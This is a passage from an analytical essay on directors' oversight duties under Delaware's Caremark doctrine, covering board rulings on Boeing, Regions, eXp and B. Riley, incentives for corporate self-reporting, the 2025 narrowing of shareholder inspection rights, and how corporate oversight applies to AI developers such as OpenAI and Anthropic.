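| One check that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| One stricter check that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| The first check, then a separate check of equal accuracy on each alert | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |

The stricter check cuts false alarms by nine-tenths but misses two disasters in five. Checking each alert a second time cuts false alarms by as much and misses only about one disaster in five. The second check has to be independent, though, so the committee cannot just ask the manager who wrote the report.

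An alert with a 4 per cent chance of being real does not justify closing a factory, but it is nearly nine times as likely as an average report to signal a disaster, so it does justify a telephone call or a visit by an engineer from another plant. A judge deciding on liability has to say whether a report was a red flag, but directors can take steps between ignoring a report and stopping production, and most warnings call for one of those.

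Directors can also group alerts by possible cause. Lost tools, debris, wrong stamps and missing removal records look like four separate agenda items, and in court the shareholders had to tie each one to the door plug. An engineer might suspect that all four came from a factory that was losing track of what its workers did. This is easier to see after the accident, but a committee that asked every six months what its open problems had in common would have some chance of seeing it beforehand, and asking would take little time.

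### What a record cannot show

Even a perfect filter would not have flagged the missing bolts, because the workers who removed them made no record.

Suppose a factory opens 200 door plugs in a year, its workers record 190 of the openings, and inspectors check all 190. Managers can truthfully tell the board that inspectors checked 100 per cent of recorded openings, although the true rate is 95 per cent. The ten unrecorded openings are probably the riskiest, since a worker who skips the paperwork may be rushed or untrained. If workers leave more openings unrecorded, the reported rate stays at 100 per cent while the true rate falls.

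An auditor can find a wrong stamp by checking the log's entries against the aircraft. To find work that nobody recorded, she has to start from a repaired aircraft and look for the entries that the repair should have produced. Workers could not reach the faulty rivets without opening the plug, so a clerk or a simple program could have caught a repair there that had no record of an opening.

According to a plea agreement that Boeing and the Justice Department filed in 2024 and a judge later rejected, the FAA had taken "numerous formal or informal actions" since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. In 2022 and 2023 managers told the audit committee that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the letters and notices were about, so Zurn held that they were not red flags.

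Her conclusion follows from the test, since directors cannot consciously ignore what they don't know. The test also means that the vague reports helped the directors in court. If each notice had included one line giving its subject, the directors would have had a better chance of spotting the problem and a weaker defence if they then did nothing. A system claim is of little use when a report arrives on time but leaves out the important detail. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) points out that the shareholders did not argue that Boeing lacked a reporting system.

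### Weak warnings that add up

Directors may also receive several warnings that are each too weak to act on. Regions, an Alabama bank, approved purchases when customers had enough money, then charged overdraft fees if other payments left their balances short before the purchases settled. It did this from August 2018 to July 2021 and eventually paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to its customers.

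A shareholder sued the directors. McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, let most of the case go ahead. She is the Chancellor, who heads the Court of Chancery, and she went through the alleged warnings one at a time:

- Letters from two senators did not count, because they asked for information or for leniency during the pandemic and did not accuse Regions of breaking the law.
- A regulator's order against another bank, USAA, did not count by itself, because it mostly concerned different practices.
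- A Federal Reserve bulletin of July 2018 did cover fees like those at Regions. McCormick doubted that it was enough on its own.
- In November 2019 the board received a draft legal complaint from Jeffrey Lee, formerly the bank's deputy general counsel. He wrote that the fees were illegal, that he had told managers so, and that they were continuing to charge them until they could replace the income.

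Lee's complaint was the strongest warning. It described what Regions was doing, but the directors also needed the bulletin's description of what regulators considered unlawful to see that the bank was breaking the law.

Several warnings about the same problem can also be stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. In the example above, one alert raises the chance of disaster from 0.5 to about 4 per cent. A second, independent alert raises it to 29 per cent, and a third to 79 per cent. A board that discusses each alert at a separate meeting and dismisses it as improbable will never notice this increase. But the calculation works only if the sources are independent. Lee cited the bulletin, so the directors could not count the two as separate opinions on what the law required.

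McCormick also considered what each director had seen. Two had retired in April 2019, after the board discussed the USAA order but before Lee's complaint arrived, and McCormick dismissed the claims against them.

### Delay as a decision

The Regions directors said they had not ignored anything. Two board committees had resolved in October 2019 to change how the bank processed payments, and after Lee's complaint the bank hired a law firm to review its practices. In December the audit committee's chair told the board that the changes would take 14 to 18 months. The fees ended in July 2021. The directors argued that their response was at worst slow, and that slowness could never amount to bad faith.

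McCormick disagreed, because people can delay on purpose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that penalised Regions, had found that the bank could have stopped sooner but kept charging the fees while it looked for income to replace them. In a later order, the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted the agency's finding that the bank chose to wait even though its compliance staff had advised that dropping the fees first carried less legal risk. If the fees came in evenly, customers were paying about $4 million a month, or about $80 million between Lee's complaint and the end of the practice.

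McCormick thought hiring lawyers was a good step but could not by itself rebut an inference of bad faith. Otherwise any board could protect itself by commissioning a memo. The shareholder had received a mostly blacked-out copy of the lawyers' memo, so we can't tell from the ruling whether the lawyers had reassured the board. The directors also pointed out that Lee had a grievance, because he had lost a promotion and claimed sex discrimination. McCormick said the directors might eventually win on such points, but she could not weigh them at the pleading stage. A month later she refused to let the directors appeal early (Reynolds, 2025, *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn't Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue Face*).

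Both Boeing and Regions took a long time to correct a known problem. Regions could have stopped the fees by deciding to, and it earned money every month it waited. Boeing could not end its stamping errors with an order, because they came from confusion among thousands of employees. When managers ask for time, directors should therefore find out what they are waiting for and whether the company profits from the wait.

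### Responses that change nothing

In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) considered a case in which the board of eXp, an online estate agency, could cite several responses to alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, two of the company's most successful agents had for years drugged and raped other agents at company events. Agents who recruit others receive a share of what their recruits earn, and the chief executive profited from the two men in this way.

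There were many warnings. In September 2020 one agent wrote on Facebook that she had been drugged at a company event, and seven other women replied that the same had happened to them. The next month an eleven-page memo describing the assaults reached an executive who sat on the board. In April 2022 an agent wrote directly to several directors. One director, who had by then heard from 20 agents, passed on advice from the company's outside lawyers to commission an independent investigation.

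The board relied on three actions. The company had ended one man's contract in 2020 but kept paying him his share of other agents' earnings. In 2022 the board opened an investigation but gave the job to five employees, including two who had been involved in turning down a victim's request to stop working under the man she accused. In February 2023 the board suspended the second man, a day after four agents sued and a few days after he had secured the right to his future payments. The director who had pressed for an outside investigation was not put forward for re-election.

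McCormick found these steps so weak that they supported an inference of bad faith. She wrote that it could reasonably be inferred that the efforts were nominal, that directors had deliberately delayed, and that all this "ran parallel to a campaign of concealment". No court has tried these allegations.

We have to ask what each of the eXp board's actions changed, because a list of them would have made the board look responsive. The second man stayed at the company for more than two years after the memo. The directors also pointed to an anonymous email system for complaints, but according to the lawsuit it was for employees, and the victims were independent contractors. McCormick contrasted this with McDonald's, whose directors acted within a month of learning about widespread sexual harassment. They brought in outside specialists, set up a new hotline and stopped forcing employees to take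 such complaints to private arbitration.

No board minutes mentioned the assaults, and the eXp directors argued that this suggested they hadn't known about them. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court had inferred that the directors never discussed listeria because the minutes didn't mention it. But McCormick refused to infer that the eXp directors hadn't heard about the assaults. Judges must favour the shareholders at this stage, which partly explains the difference. The complaint also alleged that a director had raised the assaults at two board meetings whose minutes didn't mention them. Minutes are poor evidence of what directors didn't know if the people who approve them have something to hide.

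### Where the duty stops

B. Riley, a financial firm in Los Angeles, lost about $490 million on an investment in Franchise Group, a company run by Brian Kahn, a friend of B. Riley's founder. Kahn was linked to a fraud at another firm, Prophecy. *B. Riley Board Beats Suit Over FRG Collapse* (Leonard and Brassil, 2026) notes that court filings and news reports later described him as a co-conspirator. A shareholder argued that B. Riley's directors should have foreseen the trouble.

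He had some evidence of poor work. In May 2023 Franchise Group shared new projections that cut its earnings forecast for the year by nearly 30 per cent. Three days later, according to the complaint, B. Riley's founder showed the board the old January projections. The meeting lasted a little over an hour, and the directors approved the deal in writing the next day.

In *Marchner v. Riley*, Will (2026) dismissed the suit in March. She held that a shareholder must show what directors actually knew, not just what they should have noticed. Falling earnings and risky loans are business risks and do not suggest that anyone is breaking the law. B. Riley's directors also had no duty to monitor legal compliance inside a separate company.

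These limits keep directors from being sued over every bad investment, but they also mean the duty doesn't require some of the most useful things an overseer can do. A careful director would have asked when the projections were made and looked into the other party's history. A director who did neither might have been careless, but that would not amount to bad faith.

Will gave the B. Riley board credit for hiring two law firms to look into its links with Kahn, whereas the Regions board got little for hiring one. The difference makes sense because the fraud at Prophecy was over and B. Riley's lawyers were investigating what had happened, while Regions was still charging the fees as its lawyers wrote. The two judges do seem to disagree about slow corrections in general. Will repeated a line from an earlier case that complaints about the timing of a correction "necessarily fail", but McCormick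 had rejected almost the same argument from the Regions directors six months before. McCormick distinguished the case Will later quoted, in which the board had met several times to oversee changes and prosecutors had not accused the company of breaking the law.

### Sound deference or a reward for process?

Most of the published comment on the 2026 Boeing ruling comes from law firms that advise companies, and much of it is favourable. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues at Sullivan & Cromwell, argues that reports about risks which managers are investigating and repairing may show that an oversight system is working. The firm represented Boeing and its directors. Debevoise recommends that boards record the diagnosis of each problem, the person responsible and the response, as Boeing's did. Wachtell Lipton stresses that the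 law requires directors to make a good-faith effort, not to be infallible.

The practical argument for this view is strong. If shareholders could use every frank report as evidence of disloyalty, company lawyers would advise managers to write fewer and blander reports. The board would then know less, and the next accident would be harder to prevent. A judge is also badly placed to decide whether a factory needed more training or a new way of certifying work.

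The other reading is that Boeing's directors escaped liability because they had a process, even though it had not produced results on stamping. Yim, Cohen and colleagues come closest to this reading in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. They note that the court deferred to the board's response even though violations had persisted for years. They think the ruling takes a narrower view of liability than *Brewer* did, but they accept that the facts differed. Boeing had spent years overhauling its safety system, nothing suggested that its directors had deliberately put off obeying the law, and the accident caused only minor injuries. The minor injuries should carry little weight in judging how well the directors read their reports, because the directors had no control over how many people a loose panel would hurt.

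Zurn's ruling seems right on the question before her. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and making them pay for an honest failure would discourage the reporting that Boeing had built. But her reasoning would be a poor guide for a board. She gave a lot of weight to managers' descriptions of their efforts alongside each problem, and almost any manager can attach a plan to a problem. If a plan is enough to turn a red flag yellow, the managers whom the board is supervising can control which problems it treats as serious.

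A board can learn more from whether the plan works. Suppose the directors are 70 per cent confident that managers have correctly diagnosed the stamping errors. If the diagnosis is right, the chance of a visible improvement within a year is 80 per cent. If it is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. After one year without improvement, the directors should be about 34 per cent confident in the diagnosis, and after a second, about 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but two years of "steady" errors are fairly strong evidence that managers have misunderstood the problem, however hard they are working on it.

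The committee could have decided in 2022 what it would do if the figure had not changed in a year. It might have sent engineers from outside the production line to watch employees stamp their work, or asked the FAA's inspectors what they thought was going wrong. Managers would still have run the repair, but they would not have decided whether it had failed.

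## What makes people report, ask and keep records

A board can require managers to send it every failed test, but a manager with something to hide will weigh the consequences of obeying against those of keeping quiet. Directors make a similar comparison before they ask an awkward question and when they approve the minutes. Judges, prosecutors and legislators can influence these decisions by changing who suffers when the truth comes out.

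### Officers' duty to pass warnings up

When Zurn let the first Boeing case proceed in 2021, it was unclear whether a Delaware company's officers owed a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that they do in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, over sexual harassment at the company. Workers had filed two coordinated rounds of complaints with the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. A walkout in 30 cities followed the first round, and a one-day strike in 10 cities followed the second. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst's department ignored complaints, that employees feared retaliation, that he had harassed employees himself, and that he did not report the problem to the directors.

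Part of Laster's reasoning was that directors depend on full-time managers, so nothing useful will reach them unless officers first make a good-faith effort to collect it. He also relied on agency law. An officer is the board's agent, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he knows or should know, if they matter to his work or the board would want them.

An officer's duty depends on his job. Skadden's *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty of Oversight* (2023) quotes Laster's examples, in which a chief financial officer must try to set up reporting on the company's finances, a chief legal officer must do the same for its legal affairs, and a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. Laster allowed for exceptions when a warning outside an officer's area is prominent enough. In a passage that Goodwin (2023) reprints,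 he wrote that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area".

The ruling matters because directors may rely in good faith on an officer whose failings they have no reason to suspect. Without the ruling, nobody might have been liable when a manager kept all the bad news from the board. A federal appeals court had left part of this question open in 2005. The officers of the airline Tower Air had allegedly done nothing when its director of safety told them about poor maintenance. The judges thought only bad faith could explain ignoring such reports, but they were "less sure" about the officers' failure to tell the board.

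Officers are still liable only for bad faith, and shareholders often cannot enforce the duty. Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that the claims against Fairhurst failed within weeks because the shareholders had not shown that it would be futile to ask McDonald's board to sue him. The better a board has behaved, the harder it is for shareholders to sue an officer without the board's consent.

An officer faces more legal risk if his company goes bankrupt. Jenner & Block explains that a bankruptcy administrator brought the Teligent claims for the company itself. The administrator therefore did not have to prove that asking the board to sue would be futile, and only had to show that winning was reasonably conceivable. At a healthy company, an officer who hides bad news is more likely to be dismissed or lose a bonus, penalties a board can impose without going to court.

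### When reporting pays

Suppose a company discovers that one of its sales managers has paid bribes. There is a 20 per cent chance that the authorities will find out for themselves, and if they do, they will fine the company $10 million. Silence therefore costs $2 million on average. If the authorities halve the fine for companies that come forward, reporting costs $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing.

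Reporting benefits a company only if the sanction after reporting is less than the full sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. In this example, the company has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection, so the discount for reporting would have to exceed 80 per cent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about one corporate fraud in three is detected, and at that rate the discount would have to exceed two-thirds. A company that dislikes risk might accept a slightly smaller discount, because reporting replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one.

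This condition may explain why companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal incentives to do so (Coffee, 2022). Coffee adds that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price, so managers may not worry much about the full sanction either.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, found a related problem at an earlier stage, when a company decides whether to look for misconduct at all. In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. If the company does monitor them, only three break the law, but the evidence it collects raises the chance of detection to one in two. With a fine of $10 million per offence, the company expects to pay:

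- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × $10 million = $10 million
- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × $10 million = $15 million, plus the cost of the monitoring

The company is worse off for having prevented two crimes, and a larger fine would leave it even worse off. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, where the government used the firm's own trading records and tapes of traders' phone calls as evidence.

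Arlen and Kraakman therefore argue that a company's penalty should depend partly on whether it monitored, investigated and reported. A company that avoids the fine by monitoring properly pays only for the monitoring, so the evidence it finds no longer counts against it. But if good monitoring removed the whole penalty, companies would have too little reason to prevent crime in other ways, such as changing a bonus scheme that rewards it. They prefer high penalties that are reduced, but still substantial, for companies that police themselves. They thought the federal sentencing guidelines, which had influenced Allen in *Caremark*, gave companies too little incentive to monitor or report.

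*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts can also make misconduct more attractive when deterrence is already weak. Suppose the bribes in the first example earned the company $3 million. If it stays silent, it expects to keep $1 million after the average fine of $2 million. If prosecutors cut the fine to $1.5 million for companies that report, the company reports and keeps $1.5 million, so the discount has made bribery more profitable.

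To avoid this, prosecutors would have to raise the full fine as well. If the full fine is $20 million and companies that report pay $3.5 million, silence costs a company $4 million on average. The company is then better off reporting, and it still loses $500,000 on the bribes.

These calculations assume that whoever decides is acting in the company's interest. A manager who will certainly lose his job if he admits to a failed test, but has a 20 per cent chance of losing it if he hides the result, will hide it whatever discount prosecutors offer his employer. Arlen and Kraakman note that he may also have retired or changed jobs before anyone finds out. Admati and colleagues found that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on managers as well as penalties on companies.

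A board can apply the same condition inside the company. It can treat a manager much more leniently for a problem he reports than for one he hides, and keep the right to reclaim his bonus after he has left. It will sometimes have to keep a manager who deserves to be fired because he reported the problem himself, and other managers will notice how he was treated.

Employees who only witnessed the misconduct face no fine for speaking up, but they may face retaliation. Rewards can encourage them to report, as in health care. Arlen and Kraakman warn against extending such rewards to companies, however, because a company could profit from misconduct and then collect a reward for reporting it.

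### Why directors may prefer not to know

Suppose a director is vaguely worried about a factory and is thinking of asking whether it has failed any safety tests. If it has, she will have to confront the chief executive, perhaps support an expensive recall, and explain herself in court if she does too little. When liability depends on what a director knew, she can protect herself by not asking, because no shareholder can then accuse her of ignoring the answer.

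The system claim makes this protection less reliable, because directors can also be liable for arranging not to know.

An invented example shows how strong the threat of a lawsuit has to be. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden problem. Asking burdens her with 1 unit of effort and ill feeling, and discovering a problem adds another 20, so the average burden of asking is 3 units. If she doesn't ask, half of all hidden problems eventually cause a scandal and a lawsuit, so she has a 5 per cent chance of being sued. A purely selfish director will ask only if a lawsuit would harm her by more than 60 units on average. If courts hold only one such director in ten liable, and the other nine lose nothing, the penalty for the tenth has to exceed 600 units.

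Most directors have better motives than this, and few would knowingly let customers eat contaminated food. But the example shows that the law adds little to those motives when judges rarely find anyone liable.

Directors can also remain ignorant of a great deal under the system claim. A board that has set up a committee and receives regular reports has made an effort, which usually protects its members from the claim even if they avoid a particular question, as the dismissal of the B. Riley suit suggests.

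In *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, Bubb and Cohen (2026) propose dividing the duty in two, which would make it less safe for directors to avoid asking questions. One part would cover business performance and operational risks, where company charters could still protect directors from damages for carelessness. The other would cover obedience to the law, whether or not the law was central to the business. Judges would ask whether directors had been grossly negligent in monitoring compliance, so a shareholder would no longer have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting it. More directors who were honest but inattentive could also be sued, a risk that Allen had feared would keep good people off boards.

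### How shareholders check the records later

Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, notes that liability depends on what judges infer about directors' state of mind. At the pleading stage, judges have to infer it largely from documents, which shareholders usually get through a books-and-records inspection under Section 220. A shareholder must state a proper purpose for the inspection, and one who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also offer a credible basis for suspecting it.

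Until 2025, the Delaware statute named only the company's list of shareholders and its stock ledger, then added the general phrase "other books and records". Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* explains that lawmakers had expected inspections to cover mainly board minutes and resolutions. But judges had long let shareholders see other papers too, including letters and memoranda between officers and directors.

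Broad inspections also let judges draw conclusions from what was missing. Zurn treated the lack of helpful documents from Boeing as a sign that none existed. This was a fair inference, because Boeing had every reason to produce anything that would help its directors.

If the minutes do not mention a discussion, that is stronger evidence that it did not happen when the company keeps reliable records. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a board discussed a danger, and the minutes do not mention it. If the secretary records 90 per cent of such discussions, the chance that the board discussed the danger falls to about 9 per cent. If the secretary records only half of them, it falls only to about 33 per cent. At eXp, the minutes allegedly left out discussions that had taken place.

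Careful directors therefore have a good reason to keep full minutes. The law firm Cooley advises that strong records can help a board even before a suit begins, because shareholders will see them during an inspection. Directors who saw a warning and did nothing have the opposite incentive, since a full record would prove what they knew. Both kinds of director gain from minutes that describe a thorough discussion in general terms, but a later reader learns very little from them.

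### What Delaware changed in 2025

In March 2025 the state's legislature narrowed what shareholders can obtain. Faegre Drinker (2025) and the text of the statute on Counsel Stack show that "books and records" now means a fixed list. The main items are:

- the company's charter and bylaws
- three years of minutes of shareholder meetings and of communications to shareholders generally
- minutes of board and committee meetings, records of the decisions taken, and the materials that directors received in connection with them
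- three years of annual financial statements
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

A court can no longer order a company to produce anything else, with two exceptions that Goodwin (2025) describes. If the company lacks some of the listed records, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The court may also order further records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" for them and they are necessary and essential to his purpose.

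*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes another advantage companies gained. A shareholder can no longer quote selectively from the documents he receives, because the judge may read them in full when deciding whether to dismiss the suit. The paper says this should be particularly useful to companies in oversight cases, where the two sides often dispute whether a reporting system existed. The change seems fair to both sides, since a sentence about falling standards means something different if the next paragraph describes the repair.

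The narrower list is more worrying. Marchand's complaint against Blue Bell was powerful because it compared the board's minutes with the test results managers had at the time. Under the amended law, he could still obtain the minutes and show that they did not mention listeria. But a laboratory report that never reached the directors would not be among the board's materials. He would have had to show a compelling need for it, or get the same facts from government inspection reports or former employees.

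The list therefore covers information that directors saw much better than information that managers kept from them. A manager who leaves a bad result out of the board papers now also makes it harder for shareholders to find, and directors who would rather not know about it have one more reason not to ask for it in writing.

Missing documents may also become weaker evidence that directors did not discuss a danger. Boeing had produced so many documents that the absence of one helpful to its directors was strong evidence against them. A company that produces only minutes and board papers can plausibly say that its directors discussed the danger by email.

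The exception for functional equivalents has the opposite effect, giving companies a useful incentive to take minutes. A company with proper minutes can usually hand over only those, while one that kept none may have to search its emails for a substitute. This incentive might have helped with Muilenburg's optional call after the first 737 MAX crash, when nobody took minutes. But it doesn't encourage companies to make their minutes informative.

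It is too early to say how strictly judges will apply the new rules. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling, *Moran v. Unation*. The company's largest shareholder, also its former chief executive, wanted to investigate possible mismanagement. The magistrate ordered the company to produce nearly everything he had requested, including substitutes for core records that did not exist. But the company had failed to appear, so nobody argued for a narrower reading of the rules.

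Shareholders can still meet the earlier requirements fairly easily. The Harvard forum cites two recent rulings to show that stating a proper purpose remains "a low bar". Timing can be more of a problem. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3-2 that a judge may consider evidence that emerged after the shareholder's request, but only in exceptional circumstances (Rosenello and Brown, *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence*). A shareholder who asks too early may therefore have to start again if a newspaper publishes the best evidence a month later. Skadden's *Insights* (2026) suggests that the ruling may also influence disputes over whether shareholders have a credible basis for suspicion.

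### What directors stand to lose

The settlement over the 737 MAX crashes was worth $237.5 million, which Cooley calls the largest ever in a Delaware oversight case. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to set up an ombudsperson programme to hear employees' concerns. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Meta's shareholders were seeking more than $8 billion from its leaders when their case settled on the second day of trial in July 2025 (Price and Montgomery, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and others had ignored warnings about users' data and then protected themselves by having the company pay a $5 billion fine. Bloomberg Law also reported that no shareholder had ever won by arguing that a board had completely failed to oversee a company.

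Directors seldom pay such sums themselves, because companies buy insurance for them. These policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a court has made a final finding of it. A director who settles therefore usually keeps the cover, but may forfeit it by losing at trial. The shareholders' lawyers also prefer a defendant who can pay, so both sides have a strong reason to settle before the judge rules on bad faith. When they do, other boards never learn what the judge would have thought of the defendants' conduct.

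Blue Bell's directors and officers have no insurance for the damages that Marchand's estate seeks, so they could have to pay a judgment from their own savings. Their case is therefore a harsher and much better test of personal liability than Boeing's or Meta's.

Aneiros and Woody (2023) expected oversight claims to multiply and to put more pressure on directors' insurance. Insurers could respond by asking to see a company's reporting rules and charging more if the rules were weak. Directors would then have a reason to improve them before anything went wrong. If insurers instead charged every food company more, a company with a careful board would not pay less for its insurance.

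### Whether the threat of liability changes boards

It is easier to find evidence about what judges do than about what directors do. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 published trial-court rulings after *Marchand* on whether to dismiss oversight claims. In the first 14 months, 4 of 9 claims survived. In the following two years, only 1 of 12 survived, the case against Boeing.

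This might mean that judges became stricter, boards improved, or shareholders brought weaker cases. It could also be luck. Even if the true survival rate had never changed, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of at least four of the five successes falling in the earlier group.

Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began. He concluded that *Caremark* had reshaped what boards do, but that judges had rarely held directors liable under it. He objects that lawyers and commentators have made the duty seem much more dangerous than it is, not that the courts have gone too far. By his account, the threat of liability can influence directors even if judges seldom impose it, but the threat may weaken as directors learn how rarely they do.

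Shapira writes that oversight suits now follow virtually every corporate disaster. Of the 21 claims the Weinberg Center counted, 16 failed at the pleading stage, and companies still had to pay lawyers to fight them. If suits follow every disaster and mostly fail, directors may come to see them as a result of bad luck rather than a penalty for neglect, and so have little reason to change how they oversee managers.

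Defenders of the duty give more weight to the threat of liability. Arlen wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2022 that corporate law helps motivate directors by threatening them with personal liability for deliberate breaches. This fits her earlier work with Kraakman, since a company that profits from lawbreaking will not police itself unless someone inside it has a personal reason to insist on it.

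A good test would compare how boards behaved before and after *Marchand*, with companies incorporated outside Delaware as a comparison group. This would be hard to do because minutes are private, and a board that fears a lawsuit may write more down without overseeing more closely. Boeing's board changed after 2019, but two crashes, a grounded fleet and the FAA would have given it strong reasons to change even if Delaware had no oversight duty.

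The law can make companies set up hotlines, but Soltes found that it does not ensure they work. Coffee similarly complains that prosecutors and judges give companies extraordinarily generous credit for compliance programmes that have failed.

Arlen and Kraakman offer a good explanation for this kind of box-ticking. Courts can easily check whether a company has installed a lasting device, such as a video camera or a tape recorder, but they find it much harder to judge effort, such as how carefully somebody looked for fraud. Similarly, they can check whether a board has a committee with scheduled meetings more easily than they can judge how hard directors questioned the chief executive. Liability is therefore likely to be more reliable at getting boards to set up committees than at getting directors to press for a straight answer.

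Directors can make some of that effort easier to check by keeping a dated list of the questions they have put to managers, with the answers and supporting documents. A later reader can then see which questions nobody answered. The list would protect a director who pressed for an answer, but it would also be evidence against a board that stopped asking, which may be why company lawyers are unlikely to recommend it.

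## Overseeing the companies that build AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both Delaware companies, so their directors owe the same Caremark duty as the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing. As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Regulators and outside evaluators also try to oversee these companies, and, like the directors, they know much less than the people who train the models.

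### Whom the Caremark duty protects

The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI changes the evidence directors can offer of their good faith but not the existing standard they must meet. He discusses companies that use AI to monitor themselves, for example to screen payments or sort employees' complaints, so that a program determines which warnings anyone sees. In his view, directors don't need to understand how the program works, but they should know where the company relies on it, make sure somebody tests it, and reconsider that reliance if outside evidence suggests that the program is missing problems.

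Matera's most practical point in *Algorithmic Oversight* is that directors should watch for signs that the monitoring itself has broken down. If a bank's software raises fewer alerts while regulators send more enquiries, the directors should doubt the software. Alert rates that stay level for no clear reason are another sign. But Matera accepts that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, so a board that relied on a poorly tested monitoring program would usually avoid liability.

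Companies that build AI raise a bigger difficulty, because the people a model harms may have no connection with the company. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) points out that directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and must serve its interests in good faith. If a product injures strangers, directors answer under *Caremark* only for the company's resulting losses. This mattered less at Blue Bell, because customers soon stop buying from a company whose food makes them ill. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have heard of the company that developed it, and may not be able to trace the attack to the company.

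Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $300 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people. On average it prevents $1 billion of damage, so it is well worth having. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own average loss from the accident is at most $200 million. That is less than the measure costs, so directors who considered only the company's money would reject it.

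They would not have that choice if a statute required the measure, because Delaware does not let directors treat lawbreaking as a business decision. An AI safety law therefore binds the company directly and also gives shareholders a legal violation to point to if the directors knowingly let the company break it. Akin complains that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a compliance baseline they can rely on.

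OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A board with this duty may buy the $300 million measure, but the outsiders it would protect cannot sue if the board declines. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they generally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth.

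### The OpenAI board's dispute with its chief executive

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Its directors had a duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and no shareholders could sue them for putting that mission ahead of profit. On November 17 they removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

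Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had more than once given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

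By then, the law firm WilmerHale had investigated for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

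Toner's account and the summary conflict less than they seem to. The summary addressed why the directors acted, and a board can stop trusting what it is told without knowing of any dangerous product. Directors who think a chief executive has misdescribed the company's safety processes cannot easily judge whether its products are safe.

The most detailed sworn account comes from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board that removed Altman. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He said he had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the memo's claims with the people they concerned,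 and he acknowledged relying on second-hand knowledge.

The independent directors could get information without going through the chief executive, but much of it originated with one person. They also kept their suspicions secret so that Altman could not interfere, and then had nothing they were willing to show the staff. An outside investigator working quietly for a few weeks before the vote might have confirmed or discredited the memo. A simple rule requiring managers to tell the board before any public release would also have helped. The board would either have known about ChatGPT's launch in advance and had no grievance, or been able to show a clear breach.

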